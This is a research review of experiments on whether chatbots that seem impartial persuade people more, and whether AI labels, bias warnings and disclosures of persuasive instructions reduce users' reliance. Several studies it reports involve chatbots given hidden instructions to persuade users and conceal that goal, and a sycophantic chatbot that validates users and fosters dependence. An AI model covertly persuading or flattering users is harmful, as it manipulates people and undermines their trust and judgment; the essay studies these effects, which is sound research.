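In *Feeds of Distrust*, Govers, Pareek and colleagues (2025) studied people who read online news articles and then talked to an AI chatbot. The researchers gave both the news and the chatbot a stance on the topic, and participants tended to adopt a biased narrative. A chatbot that repeats an article's stance may look like a second source that confirms it. A no-opinion claim could strengthen that impression, because the chatbot would seem to have no reason of its own to agree.

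An older experiment found that slant can influence people even when they do much of the writing themselves. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. It was built on GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, and hidden instructions slanted its suggestions either toward the view that social media is good for society or toward the view that it is bad. Participants could accept the suggestions word by word or ignore them.

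People who wrote with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote without help to argue in their posts that social media was good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Some participants may have accepted suggestions to finish sooner, since the effect was largest among those who wrote quickly. But it persisted among people who spent four to six minutes on the task. It also appeared in a survey afterwards, where 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written without help. The effects on survey opinions were small, with a Cohen's d of 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one.

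People who wrote without help are an imperfect comparison group, because using any assistant might change how people think about a subject. But the two assistants shifted people's views in opposite directions, which getting help wouldn't do by itself. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that some participants may have inferred their opinions from what they had just written. An assistant that only answers questions would influence people less in this way.

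Most participants didn't realise how one-sided the assistant was. Raters judged that 86% of its full-sentence suggestions supported the side it was meant to favour, yet most users agreed that the suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". Only 10% of those who shared the assistant's view noticed an imbalance, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. These two groups are approximate, because the researchers asked people only afterwards what they had believed at the start. Most participants also didn't think the assistant had affected their argument.

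These users saw balance in suggestions that had very little, although the assistant was not built to claim any. They may have expected software to be fair, or just found the suggestions sensible. Either way, people can trust slanted text too much even when the assistant doesn't claim to have no opinions.

The results of all four studies are consistent with a no-opinion claim greatly increasing the influence of slant, but also with it having no effect. Experiments that change what people believe about a source come closer to separating these possibilities. The results from Jakesch and colleagues suggest that a direct test should include many people who disagree with the slant. Only one in ten users on the assistant's side noticed an imbalance, so a no-opinion claim could reduce suspicion in few of them. It could make more difference to the three in ten opponents who noticed, especially if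 it persuaded them that the assistant had no side.

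## Does believing a chatbot impartial make it more persuasive?

A no-opinion claim can cause undue trust only if people rely more on a chatbot when they believe it is impartial. Fisher and colleagues couldn't tell whether this happens, because they didn't control which participants noticed the chatbots' bias. A better test is to give randomly chosen people a reason to doubt a chatbot's impartiality, and then have everyone talk to the same chatbot.

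*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 US adults that tests whether perceived neutrality affects how much people rely on a chatbot. The experiment didn't vary whether the chatbot claimed to have no opinions, so it can't show whether that claim makes a chatbot seem neutral.

### Correcting six economic beliefs

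In December 2025 and January 2026, the researchers asked people about six claims that they classed as misconceptions because they conflict with the consensus among academic economists:

- The federal government should cut spending when its finances are in trouble, as a household would.
- Rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing.
- Every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a US citizen.
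- Trade deficits are bad because they cost factories and jobs.
- Tax cuts pay for themselves.
- Buying American-made products makes the country wealthier.

The researchers chose the six misconceptions so that they wouldn't all suit the same party. The first is partly a judgement about what the government should do, so "misconception" is a strong word for it. For each claim, participants picked either the misconception or an opposing statement and rated how strongly they agreed with their choice, from 0 to 4. In the initial pool of 2,414 people, 93% agreed at least moderately with one or more of the misconceptions. The researchers drew each person's topic at random from the ones that person believed.

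Participants knew they would be talking to ChatGPT. The model, GPT-4.1, had instructions to win them over to the economists' view with whatever arguments and tone would persuade them most, without inventing evidence. After three exchanges, participants answered the original question again. Anyone who now chose the opposing statement scored 0.

Before the conversation, the researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. The control group saw only a waiting screen. A second group read a general warning that no system is perfectly neutral and that they should treat the answers as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth".

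The other two groups read directional warnings that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party's views. Republicans read that it leaned left, and Democrats that it leaned right. The stronger version added accurate information about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and genuine photographs of him. Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and saw him with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had criticised their party, and saw him with Trump.

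| Group | Average fall in agreement with the misconception (points on a 0–4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion compared with control (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.20 | |
| General warning | about 1.17 | about 2% |
| Directional warning | 0.93 | 23% (9% to 35%) |
| Directional warning with facts about Altman | 0.86 | 28% (16% to 40%) |

Every group talked to the same model under the same instructions, so the differences must come from what people had read about it. Both directional warnings reduced persuasion significantly compared with either the control or the general warning. The material about Altman seems to have added little, since the 0.07-point gap between the two directional warnings is well within the margin of error.

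The supplement to the study's preprint, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, estimates that the general warning reduced persuasion by 0.026 points, with a standard error of 0.089. That result is consistent with anything from a 12% gain in persuasion to a 17% loss, so the warning may have had a modest effect that the experiment did not detect.

The stronger directional warning also made complete changes of mind rarer. Among people who had strongly agreed with a misconception, 34.4% of the control group abandoned it altogether, compared with 22.1% of those who read that warning. Even so, people who read that ChatGPT was biased against their party shifted their views 72% as far, on average, as people who read no warning.

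The pattern appeared on four of the six topics, although the groups for each topic were too small to compare reliably. The warnings had a larger effect on Democrats than on Republicans, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. DiGiuseppe and Robison also found no evidence that the effect depended on how partisan people were, how much they knew about the topic, or how much they had trusted AI beforehand. The last result is a little surprising, since people who trusted AI more had more trust to lose. But the trust question was about whether chatbots give reliable information, not whether they are politically impartial.

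### Warned users argued more

The researchers had preregistered three possible explanations: people might stop making an effort, dismiss what ChatGPT told them, or argue with it. To test these, they counted the words each participant wrote and had another OpenAI model compare 2,010 of the conversations in pairs. For each pair, the model judged which participant was more argumentative and, in a separate run, which was more dismissive. A statistical model then turned these judgments into a score for each person, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses.

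People who read the stronger directional warning wrote more and argued more than the control group. They showed little sign of being more dismissive, but this was harder to measure because few participants were dismissive at all. DiGiuseppe and Robison conclude that the warning stirred party loyalties and that people responded by looking for counterarguments.

This kind of resistance may help less when a chatbot gives a slanted answer while claiming to have no opinion. Participants in this experiment already held a view, and ChatGPT openly argued against it. A user who asks for a neutral explanation of rent control may have no view to defend, and so no reason to argue.

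The experiment also didn't measure undue trust. ChatGPT was arguing for the economists' consensus, so by the researchers' own standard the warnings made people's beliefs less accurate. The researchers expect similar effects on other political topics because the change was in the users rather than the model. If so, which is plausible, believing a chatbot impartial would make its slanted answers more persuasive as well as its accurate ones, but the researchers didn't slant any answers in this experiment.

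The stronger warning reduced persuasion by 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), but reduced general trust in AI chatbots by only 0.10. This may be partly because the trust question was about chatbots in general. Ratings of how persuasive the particular conversation had been fell by 0.31.

People can also trust AI less without relying on it less. *Countering AI-generated misinformation* reports two experiments with a total of 1,223 people. Discrediting AI as a source beforehand lowered general trust in AI-generated information but didn't significantly reduce a misleading article's influence on people's reasoning.

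### Why 28% isn't the value of seeming neutral

The directional warnings gave people a reason to stop assuming that ChatGPT was impartial, but they also told them that it favoured their political opponents. Someone might resist a source she associates with the other party even if she had never thought it neutral. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 28% of ChatGPT's persuasive power comes from people's belief that it is impartial.

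Other research suggests that a party label does little by itself. In *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, an experiment with 3,231 people in the United Kingdom and the United States, participants were about as open to other views whether a counterargument came from a supporter of their own party or of an opposing one. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite similar findings on policy information, and note that their warnings reduced persuasion by more than a party label alone would be expected to. If so, most of the 28% reduction could be due to participants no longer seeing the chatbot as impartial.

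But the warnings went further than a party label. They told people the chatbot might be biased against their side's positions, and the stronger one told Republicans about a comparison between Trump and Hitler. Hostility of that sort can make information much less persuasive. The same researchers cite an experiment on the Affordable Care Act in which information moved opinion by 6 percentage points in ordinary conditions, but by only 3 points when it was uncivil and the experimenters had first reinforced people's party identities.

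The general warning might have separated the two effects, since it raised doubts about neutrality without naming a party. But it also reassured people that developers design these systems to give balanced responses and use techniques to reduce bias. If people still thought ChatGPT was as neutral as before, we would expect the warning to have no effect, even if perceived neutrality matters a lot. Participants rated ChatGPT's political bias after the conversation, with "relatively neutral" as one option. The data are public, so other researchers could check whether fewer people chose that option after the general warning.

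The 28% could also be too low. It comes from comparing everyone who received the warning with everyone who didn't, but some people in the control group already thought ChatGPT was biased against them, and some of those who read the warning presumably didn't believe it. Between 20% and 24% of participants couldn't correctly recall what bias, if any, the researchers had mentioned.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of the control group and 70% of the warned group thought ChatGPT was biased against their party. The warning would then have changed the beliefs of half the people who read it. If the whole average loss of 0.34 points came from that half, they would have been persuaded by an average of 0.68 points less, more than half of the control group's 1.20.

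Finally, most of the control group had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics, so they poorly represent people who firmly believe that a chatbot is impartial. The experiment measured the effect of leading people without a strong opinion to suspect a hostile bias. A no-opinion claim would instead make them more confident that the chatbot is impartial, and that effect could be much smaller or larger than 28%.

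### Does the same argument work better from a machine?

Other researchers have kept the chatbot's politics the same and varied whether people think they are talking to an AI or a person. If people regard AI as impartial, and impartiality makes a source more persuasive, the same model should change more minds when people know it is AI than when they think it is a person.

In *Artificial Influence?*, Goel, Bergeron and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,690 Americans who each held at least one false or unsupported belief. Those in the treatment groups had up to five rounds of conversation with ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers told some of them the truth, others that they were talking to an expert on the topic, and the rest that they were talking to a fellow survey respondent who disagreed with them.

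The conversations made people less certain of their false beliefs under all three labels, and 29% of participants switched to the accurate alternative. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) gives the example of someone who at first believed there was widespread voter fraud in the 2020 presidential election and later chose the opposite statement. The beliefs that persisted were about the causes of climate change and the safety of COVID-19 vaccines.

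ChatGPT was significantly more persuasive when presented as an expert than as a fellow respondent, but not when presented under its own name. This counts somewhat against the idea that impartiality persuades. The fellow respondent was an ordinary person who openly disagreed with the participant, so ChatGPT should have had an advantage if people thought it was more impartial and cared about that. People may have given ChatGPT credit for impartiality but marked it down for something else, such as a reputation for making things up.

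Goel and colleagues also tested the idea more directly by asking people how objective they thought AI was. Those who thought it more objective were not significantly more persuaded by the conversations labelled as ChatGPT. Beliefs about how knowledgeable AI is made no significant difference either.

This is the most direct evidence against the link, but it is weaker than a randomised test. People who think AI is objective may differ from others in ways that affect how easily they change their minds. For example, they may use chatbots more and have already heard ChatGPT's case against their belief, leaving less room for a further shift. DiGiuseppe and Robison designed their experiment partly to avoid this problem. Showing that an effect is stronger in some people than in others also takes a much larger sample than showing that it exists, so a moderate influence of perceived objectivity could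 have gone undetected.

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) also found that the label made little difference. The researchers asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that most experts would reject. GPT-4o then argued against it over two rounds. Half the participants thought they were talking to an AI and half to an "expert". The researchers also varied whether the model wrote in a human-like style.

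Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and confidence in the other beliefs fell by about 5. Neither the label nor the style had a significant effect. The data favoured a statistical model without label or style over one that included them, by a factor of about 518,000. That comparison removed six terms at once. If each contributed equally, the evidence against any one of them, including the label, would be about 9 to 1, which is solid but not overwhelming.

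The deception seems to have worked on many participants. Of those told they were talking to an expert, 45% later wrote something showing they believed they had talked to a human, while 21% suspected an AI and the rest wrote too little to tell. More people dropped out of the expert group (47.5%, versus 42.7% of the AI group), but the result was the same when the researchers assumed none of the dropouts had changed their minds.

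Boissin and colleagues conclude that AI persuades people through the facts and evidence it presents, rather than because they see it as trustworthy or impartial. Their results support the first part of this conclusion better than the second. They show that people didn't need to know the model was an AI to be persuaded by it. But people may also consider an unnamed expert impartial, and may expect an expert to know more than a chatbot. Two sources can be equally persuasive because people trust them equally, or because one seems fairer and the other better informed.

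### Two studies in which neutrality and openness moved together

The argument that seeming impartial makes chatbots more persuasive often rests on a 2025 study. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026), a review of the problems with chatbots that speak in a single voice, cites it as evidence that users resist opposing views less from a chatbot than from a person, because the chatbot seems less biased and less intent on persuading them.

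Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025, also presented as *Receptive to AI*) ran four experiments in which a total of 2,061 participants received messages that opposed their views on potentially polarising issues. Participants thought AI sources were less biased, more informative and less intent on persuading them than human sources, and they were more receptive to the messages from AI. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, people in the third experiment were also more willing to share the opposing arguments and look for more of them when they thought the source was AI. In the fourth, they felt less animosity towards the other side.

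These outcomes fall short of persuasion, since someone can hear an argument out, and even pass it on to a friend, without changing her mind. The three differences in how people saw AI also occurred together, so it is hard to tell whether receptiveness depended on the apparent lack of bias or on one of the others. Persuasive intent could matter especially here, because DiGiuseppe and Robison's ChatGPT was plainly trying to change people's minds and may have lost this advantage before anyone considered its politics.

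Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the effect needs further experimental confirmation. They are less careful when they cite the study as evidence that people see chatbots as "neutral" or "objective", because its results show only that AI seemed less biased than human sources.

A newer experiment found the reverse. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) studied 554 people in Britain and the United States with negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, then either debated it for three rounds with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 or, in the control group, talked to the model about the fire service. Some debaters knew their partner was an AI. Others thought it was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and the researchers added delays and occasional spelling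 mistakes to make the model seem human.

Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by about 7 points out of 100 among participants who knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 points among those who thought they were talking to a person. The researchers had expected the AI label to work better, but participants thought the AI was less neutral than the supposed human, by about half a standard deviation. In an exploratory analysis, this difference in perceived neutrality accounted statistically for about two thirds of the gap between the groups (3.9 of 5.9 points).

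That is a much larger role for neutrality than the other studies suggest, and there are good reasons to doubt the exact figure. Participants rated their partner's neutrality after the debate, and being persuaded may have led some to see their partner as fair. The researchers also excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have left a more trusting set of people in the human group. They made no equivalent exclusion in the AI group.

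### Separating the label from the belief

Studies of the label "AI" have had mixed results. The label made people more receptive in Lu and colleagues' experiments and harder to persuade in Ballot and colleagues', while Boissin and colleagues found no difference. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that policy messages were about equally persuasive whether people thought AI or a human had written them.

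The label probably has no fixed effect because it changes several beliefs at once, and those beliefs depend on whom the AI is compared with. An AI may seem impartial compared with a political opponent, but less knowledgeable than an expert. Compared with a trainee social worker who has no obvious stake in the argument, it may seem to speak for a large company. The topic could also matter, since people who distrust vaccines may associate a chatbot that defends vaccination with the authorities they already distrust. Ballot and colleagues suggest that health feels more personal than the conspiracy theories in the earlier work, and that people had become warier of AI by the time of their experiment.

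Two studies measured how biased the human and the machine seemed and found a difference. In both, people were more open to the source that seemed less biased, whether it was the machine or the human. This supports the idea that perceived neutrality makes a source more persuasive, but does not establish it, because people may also describe a source as neutral when they like what it tells them.

The same problem affects a result in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, where people debated either a human or an AI without knowing which. Those who believed their opponent was an AI had 37% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's position. But they reported this belief after the debate, so being persuaded may have influenced it, since people may prefer to think they lost an argument to a machine rather than a person.

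When a chatbot says "I have no opinions," the AI label matters less than what users believe about its impartiality, because someone using ChatGPT already knows that it is an AI. The claim can only change what she thinks being an AI implies. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment comes closest to this situation, because every participant knew the chatbot was ChatGPT and only the information about its bias varied. It gives good evidence that people are harder to persuade when they suspect the chatbot is biased against their side. It also suggests that the arguments themselves account for most of the persuasion, since most of the effect remained after the warning. Goel's finding on perceived objectivity is a reason to doubt that greater confidence in a chatbot's impartiality would increase persuasion as much as suspicion of bias reduces it.

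Adding two more groups to the experiment would be one way to find out. The first would read, truthfully, that independent testers had found no consistent lean in the model's answers on the topic. If this group were more persuaded than the control group, belief in impartiality would have made the chatbot more persuasive. The second would read that ChatGPT leaned towards their own party. This would remove the assumption of impartiality without making the chatbot seem hostile, so if this group were less persuaded than the control group, it would suggest that people value neutrality itself and don't merely resist their opponents.

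The second group's results would need to be interpreted carefully, however. A Democrat who thinks ChatGPT leans left may find its argument against rent control more convincing because it seems to go against the chatbot's own side. The researchers would therefore need to include topics on which the chatbot argued for the participant's side as well as against it.

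## Do warnings and disclosures make users rely on answers less?

If people rely too much on a slanted answer because they think the assistant is impartial, a notice that gives them reason to doubt its impartiality might help. Researchers have tested notices ranging from "this is AI" to a card that quotes the chatbot's instructions. Some halved the chatbot's influence, and others had no measurable effect. None of the experiments paired a notice with a claim to have no opinions, so they don't show whether a notice can correct a false impression created by that claim.

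A notice can also lower trust without reducing reliance. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes an experiment in which people who learned that AI had written some advice rated the source as less competent but were just as willing to use or share the advice. Someone who saw only the ratings could wrongly conclude that the label had made people more careful.

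### "This is AI"

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues tested the simplest kind of notice, a label saying who wrote a message. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a message arguing for one of four policies that few people have firm views about, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages. Some participants were told that the author was an "expert AI model", others that it was a human policy expert, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

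The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this increase by only 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). It also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. The word "expert" in the label may have offset some suspicion of AI, so a plainer label might have had a slightly larger effect.

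In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested an AI label in live conversations. In late July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each gave their view on one of 60 policies and then exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot built on a GPT-5.6 model. Participants knew the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. The chatbot had hidden instructions to persuade them with facts and evidence and not to reveal this goal.

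One group saw no notice. A second group had to spend at least ten seconds on a card explaining that they were about to talk to an AI chatbot, not a person, and a banner repeated this throughout the chat. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without the notice and 13.1 points with it. After the researchers adjusted for participants' starting views, the difference was 0.06 points.

A small experiment can miss a real effect, so failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test, which assumes that the label has a meaningful effect unless the data contradict this. Before collecting data, they defined a meaningful effect as at least 3.7 points in either direction. To rule out an effect that large, the 90% confidence interval had to lie entirely between −3.7 and 3.7. It ran from −1.97 to 2.08, so the label counted as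 equivalent to no label.

"Equivalent" here means close enough for the researchers' purposes. Neither this experiment nor the one on written messages can rule out a reduction of 1.5 points, about an eighth of the chatbot's effect, but both make a much larger reduction unlikely.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to ensure users know they are interacting with AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr modelled their label on this requirement and used the European Commission's badge for AI-generated content. Their experiment suggests that a chatbot that complies with the rule can be just as persuasive as one without a label. The rule could still help people who would otherwise mistake a chatbot for a person, but the experiment included hardly any of them. Even without a label, 98% of participants knew they had talked to an AI, and almost 30%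 falsely remembered seeing a label.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the label failed because people already knew what it disclosed. That fits their own experiment, but it can't be the whole explanation. In the study of written messages, only 31% of people who saw no label thought AI had written the text, so the label was new information to most readers, but it still made no difference.

A better explanation may be that knowing who wrote an argument doesn't tell a reader what is wrong with it. The case for paying student athletes is equally strong or weak whoever wrote it. A picture of a riot, by contrast, is good evidence of a riot only if someone photographed it, so learning that AI made the picture removes most of its value as evidence. In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims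 by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations.

### A disclaimer about the data

A notice can also give people a reason to doubt what an AI tells them. The German researchers who compared a chatbot with a professor had already tested such a notice in October 2023. They showed 508 adults the same information about sunscreen in a conversation with ChatAI. Half of the participants first read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown, which might lower the quality of its answers.

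The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. It did make the chatbot seem slightly less objective. That difference was statistically significant but smaller than the minimum the researchers had set in advance as meaningful, so they rejected their prediction.

Many participants may not have taken in the disclaimer, since 55% failed a check of whether they remembered being told about the chatbot's data sources. But excluding them didn't change the results, so inattention is probably not the only explanation. The disclaimer was also vague, and people who learn that a chatbot's sources are unknown still can't tell which of its statements about sunscreen to doubt.

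This experiment measured trust but not reliance. The researchers didn't compare what the two groups would have recommended, so the results can't show whether a standing notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" makes people less likely to act on ChatGPT's answers.

### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

The third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the same AI label, along with a warning that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. Their card also included the position the chatbot would argue for and the opening part of its instructions. Participants read that the chatbot would use facts and expert opinions and that it was supposed to hide its goal.

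Support for the policy rose by 6.3 points in this group, about half as much as in the other two. The chatbot's server had no information about which notice a participant had seen, so the chatbot couldn't have adjusted its arguments. The estimates showed less persuasion in this group for all 60 policies. The statistical method makes such agreement more likely because it pulls each policy's estimate towards the overall average, but the reduction also appeared separately in the more and less persuadable halves of the set.

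About a fifth of the group didn't correctly recall the disclosure afterwards. If it had no effect on those people, it reduced persuasion among the others by about 8.6 points. But the disclosure could have made some people more wary during the conversation even if they later forgot it, so 8.6 may be too high.

Trust and reliance fell together in this case. Compared with people who saw only the AI label, those who saw the full disclosure rated the chatbot about 5 points colder on a 100-point scale and thought it was more manipulative. They also reported arguing with it more in their heads, and 15.5% of them used a phrase such as "I disagree" or "not convinced" in their messages at least once, compared with about 7% in each of the other groups. They weren't significantly angrier, and they didn't cut the conversation short. The stronger directional warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment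 also made people argue more.

The participants blamed the campaign as well as the chatbot. They found its methods less acceptable and more strongly supported holding such organisations publicly accountable. The AI label alone did not have these effects.

The experiment can't show which part of the card mattered, because the card revealed the chatbot's position, its method and its instruction to hide its goal all at once. That instruction may have made participants especially suspicious. Some participants may also have changed their minds more than they reported, because people who have just read that a chatbot will try to change their opinion may be reluctant to admit that it succeeded.

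### Does a warning need to say which way?

A newer study counts against one possible explanation for why the card worked, which is that it told people which way the chatbot would push, so they knew which claims to discount. That explanation would also explain why DiGiuseppe and Robison's directional warnings clearly reduced persuasion, while their general one had no detectable effect.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. In the first, participants talked about housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, participants discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage, with xAI's Grok 4.5. The researchers instructed the models to argue against each participant's initial view, or in a randomly chosen direction if that view was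 close to neutral.

The study's general warning said that language models make mistakes and "can also have motives beyond just providing accurate information". It added that people can prompt the models to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. It didn't say what the model in the participant's conversation would argue. A second version, used only with Grok, added that the model had instructions to persuade the participant to agree or disagree with the question.

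Across both experiments, the general warning reduced persuasion by 46% (confidence interval 33% to 58%). In the Grok experiment, it reduced the shift in people's attitudes by 3.2 points out of 100, and the version that revealed the direction reduced it by 3.5. These two results are statistically indistinguishable, but each has a margin of error of more than 3 points, so naming the direction may have helped somewhat more than the experiment could detect.

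Pooled over both experiments, the warnings reduced attitude change by only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, a smaller effect than the percentages suggest. However, the outcome in the housing experiment included not just stated opinions but also a decision about whether a $100 donation should go to an organisation opposed to gentrification or one in favour of zoning reform. The study has not yet been peer reviewed.

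Chance is unlikely to explain why this general warning had a different effect from DiGiuseppe and Robison's, whose results were inconsistent with a reduction of more than about 17%. The model doesn't explain it either, because both studies used GPT-4.1. The topics may have contributed. DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot challenged beliefs that conflict with the consensus among economists, whereas Orchinik and Rand's argued about contested political questions. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs.

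The wording may matter more. DiGiuseppe and Robison's general warning came with a reassurance that developers aim for balance, and the sunscreen disclaimer was about poor data and gave no hint of a motive. Orchinik and Rand's warning raised the possibility that someone had told the model to manipulate users. The notices that clearly reduced reliance all gave people reason to suspect either a motive or a hostile political bias.

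This would make sense if users infer impartiality from a lack of opinions. A user who thinks a chatbot is impartial may become more careful when she learns that someone could have made it favour a side. But nobody has compared a warning about motives with an otherwise identical warning about errors, so this remains a hypothesis.

The results also apply only in a limited way to everyday assistants. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could truthfully tell people that the chatbot had instructions to change their minds, because the researchers had written those instructions. A model that leans because of its training text may have no such instructions, so a truthful notice about it would be more like the notices that had little effect.

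Naming the direction of the slant in a warning could also matter more when the slant is subtle than it did here. A chatbot that openly argues for the death penalty shows its side in its first message, so a warning that names the side adds little. Someone reading a calm summary of the rent control debate may not realise which side it favours, and a general warning wouldn't give her that information.

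Orchinik and Rand's warnings made people rely less on the chatbot but did not significantly reduce their trust in generative AI overall. That trust fell by 0.8 points out of 100, and the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 2.4 to a rise of 0.7. Lower trust in the particular chatbot may still have contributed to the drop in reliance. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about the chatbot itself and found that people did judge it more harshly.

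### Labels that name a political lean

No published experiment appears to have shown users a label describing a model's measured political lean, such as "This model's answers on housing tend to favour the left", and then tested how much they relied on its ordinary answers. DiGiuseppe and Robison came closest, but they told each party that ChatGPT favoured the other, which can't have been true in both cases.

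A related study, *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), gave chatbots a partisan identity, either the participant's own side or the opposing one, and had them agree or disagree with the participant. People whose chatbot defied expectations, by being on their side but disagreeing or being on the other side but agreeing, trusted AI less afterwards than people whose chatbot was on their side and agreed.

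The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and the comparison can't isolate the effect of defying expectations. People may simply trust a chatbot less when it disagrees with them or is aligned with the other political side. Still, the same kind of conversation that lowered trust also reduced political polarisation, another sign that trust ratings are a poor guide to a chatbot's influence.

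The result also suggests that if a label says a model leans left and the model then makes a good conservative argument, a user might trust it less for being inconsistent, even though the answer was more balanced than the label led her to expect. This is only a possibility, because a partisan character is quite different from a factual label on an ordinary assistant.

### When the chatbot takes the user's side

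In most of these experiments, the chatbot was meant to change people's minds. Many slanted answers will instead match what users already believe. The best evidence on warnings about such answers comes from studies of personal disputes.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic chatbot trusted it more and became less willing to repair the relationship. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a warning banner could prevent this. The researchers asked 2,610 people to discuss a dispute from their own lives, such as one about excluding someone, with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

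One group saw no banner, and a second saw "This chatbot is AI, not human", which had no significant effect on anything the researchers measured. A third group read that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. A fourth read the same warning plus a statement that such agreement had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being. The table shows how the last two groups differed from the group without a banner, in standard deviations. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals for the two outcomes that reflect the chatbot's influence on how people judged their own dispute.

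| Outcome | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot (for example, its honesty) | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

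Both warnings significantly lowered trust and perceived objectivity, but neither significantly changed how right people thought they were or whether they wanted to apologise or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings can change how people see a chatbot without reducing its influence, and so may give a false sense of protection.

The warning labels showed no reliable benefit, but the contrast is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The labels lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were right by 0.08 or 0.09. These effects are almost the same size, though only the first was statistically significant. The sunscreen disclaimer lowered perceived objectivity by about 0.19 standard deviations, but its researchers treated that as too small to count. The two studies' findings seem to conflict on whether a notice can change perceptions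 partly because the studies used different thresholds.

Ibrahim and colleagues also required the confidence interval to exclude any improvement of 0.15 standard deviations or more before concluding that a warning didn't work. Of the four intervals in the table, only the one for the stronger warning's effect on willingness to repair the conflict meets that standard. The other three don't rule out a small benefit.

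A small benefit might be worth having. Every participant talked to the sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how much the chatbot had influenced them. If flattery had raised people's belief that they were right by a hypothetical 0.2 standard deviations, a fall of 0.09 would remove nearly half of that influence, about the same proportion as in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

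Flattery could still be harder to resist than argument. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the warnings didn't make people feel less understood, validated or cared for, and suggest that this feeling may be what sways them. Someone may accept that chatbots flatter people in general but believe that this one judged her case correctly. She also has little reason to look for flaws in an answer that says she was right, and looking for flaws seems to be how people resisted the chatbots in the other experiments.

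The subject of the conversation may matter too, since people judge their own behaviour differently from a policy on drug imports, but one political study suggests that it isn't the whole explanation. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, Marvel and Ju (2026) found in *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* that warning labels didn't reduce how overconfident sycophantic chatbots made people in political discussions. Becoming overconfident is different from adopting a new view, but slanted answers that favour the user's own side could plausibly cause it.

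Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results are more encouraging. Their chatbot argued for its assigned policy even when the participant already supported it. Supporters argued with it much less than opponents did, but the full disclosure seemed to increase arguing by a similar amount in both groups. The test was too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference in the disclosure's effect. Those supporters had also read that the chatbot was trying to strengthen their view, which is much more specific than a banner saying that it may agree with them.

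So recognising a bias may not be enough to resist it, especially when the user likes the answer. Fisher and colleagues similarly found no significant difference in how much biased chatbots influenced people who noticed the bias and people who didn't, though their analysis also had weaknesses. A user who learns that her assistant tends to agree with her might rate it as less objective but still accept its explanation of why her side is right about rent control.

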